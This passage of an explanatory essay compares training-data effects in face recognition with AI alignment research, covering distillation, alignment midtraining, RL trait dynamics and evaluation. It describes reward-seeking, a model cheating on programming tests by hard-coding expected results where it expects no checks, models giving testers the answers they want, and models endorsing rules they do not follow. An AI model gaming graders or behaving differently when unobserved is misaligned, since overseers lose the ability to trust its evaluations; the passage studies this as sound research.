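Inspecting the data more closely may not be enough either. Developers often train a new "student" model on the output of an existing "teacher" model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a teacher's preference passed to the student even after other language models had screened the teacher's answers for signs of it. This happened even when those models were told what to look for.

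A milder version of this problem occurs in vision. When researchers trained networks on equal numbers of photographs of men and women for every label, the networks still strengthened the link between gender and the labels, probably through features nobody had labelled.

### When 2% of the examples decide the outcome

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet, so they hope the model will generalise from the examples it gets. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model one motive and then training it on a few examples of another.

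The model's task was to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It could follow a charter of fairness rules, or it could choose the cheapest crew. The experiment had three main steps:

1. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
2. After general training in following instructions, they trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.
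3. They tested it on assignments where the two led to different choices.

The model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, with a model trained on documents about maximising profit, making 2% of the examples conflict with those documents cut the model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

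The 164 conflicting examples, 2% of that stage's data, were the only ones that distinguished between the motives. The other 98% fit both equally well. A developer therefore needs to know which examples distinguish good behaviour from bad, not just how many good examples there are.

Descriptions of good behaviour also generalised weakly. In another test, the researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules in the examples and covered the other two only in the documents. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

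The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from a single training run. Evidence from commercial developers is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which the benefits of similar documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and an OpenAI study in which the benefits tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The photographs used to train a face recognition network exist before training starts, so a developer can count, relabel or replace them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. The developer chooses the tasks and the grader that scores the model's attempts, but can't inspect those attempts in advance.

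Training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simulation that an unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with something rewarded, and less common when the correlation was negative. The trait couldn't spread if no available action showed it.

The paper describes these changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, a simple version is

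change in share = share × (1 − share) × (difference in success rate) ÷ (average success rate)

Suppose a model tries to work out what the grader wants in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. After one round of training, the share of these attempts rises to 11.8%. If the success rates stay the same, it exceeds 50% after 13 rounds.

Now suppose that cleaner pretraining text had lowered the starting share to 1%. The share would still pass half, but only after 26 rounds. In this example, better data delays the trait but doesn't stop it unless the starting share is exactly zero. Real training is more complicated because both kinds of attempt improve with practice, but the example is a reason to doubt that a good result before reinforcement learning will last. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also treats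 pretraining as setting the starting point for reinforcement learning, and describes rich-get-richer dynamics.

More varied training could make models more prone to reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high score and acting on that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and reward-seeking is one such strategy.

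Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the skills specific to each, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. In either case, all 10,000 attempts could strengthen a general habit of working out what the grader rewards.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same idea, assumes that reward-seeking is an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. Otherwise, more diversity needn't favour reward-seeking. The post reports only simulations and proposes experiments on real language models to test these assumptions.

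The evidence from real models conflicts. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning in one OpenAI model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect.

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI reports that training on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. So the prediction about diversity isn't a reason to train narrowly, but it does mean that a developer who adds more kinds of task also has to check what the grader rewards in each one. If the grader gives high scores to convincing falsehoods, adding tasks with the same grader won't correct the fault, just as adding photographs with the same wrong labels doesn't help a face recognition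 network.

### How far the comparison with face recognition holds

The makeup of the training data matters in both fields, but equal amounts of data don't have equal effects. Face recognition networks trained on equal numbers of women and men still made more errors on women. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents about good and bad AI behaviour each made up about 1% of the text. Before post-training, the good examples lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 percentage points on questions the documents covered, while the bad examples raised it by 6 points.

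Some settings that an operator chooses after training can also outweigh the data. A higher threshold removes most of a face recognition system's false matches without retraining, and a search tool can give a language model the knowledge that its developer filtered out. But telling the ordinary model to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered its bad choices only from 41% to 34% in the two-option tests after post-training, much less than the good examples did.

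The comparison is weakest on measurement. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a tester with correct labels can count each group's errors and see whether new data reduced them. To count deceptions, a tester has to decide whether a false statement was a mistake or an attempt to mislead. That depends on what the model represented internally, which the statement alone may not reveal.

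Some faults produce no visible error during testing. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code. It reasons that the grader would probably catch this, so it doesn't cheat. A tester who looked only at the code would record a success, but the model might cheat on a task where it expected nobody to check.

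A language model can also produce the answers that a tester wants. Tice and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. They reasonably took this as evidence that the questions measure obvious misalignment, but it also means that a capable model can get a nearly perfect score by recognising the right answer, whatever it would do in a real situation.

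Baines and colleagues found a gap between what models said and what they did. One model followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13% of the time, but in conversation they endorsed it about equally often. The researchers could tell the models apart because they had built a task in which the charter conflicted with the lowest price, and they knew which choice each motive would produce. To measure whether new data had made a fault such as deception rarer in a commercial model, a developer would first have to find the situations that reveal it.
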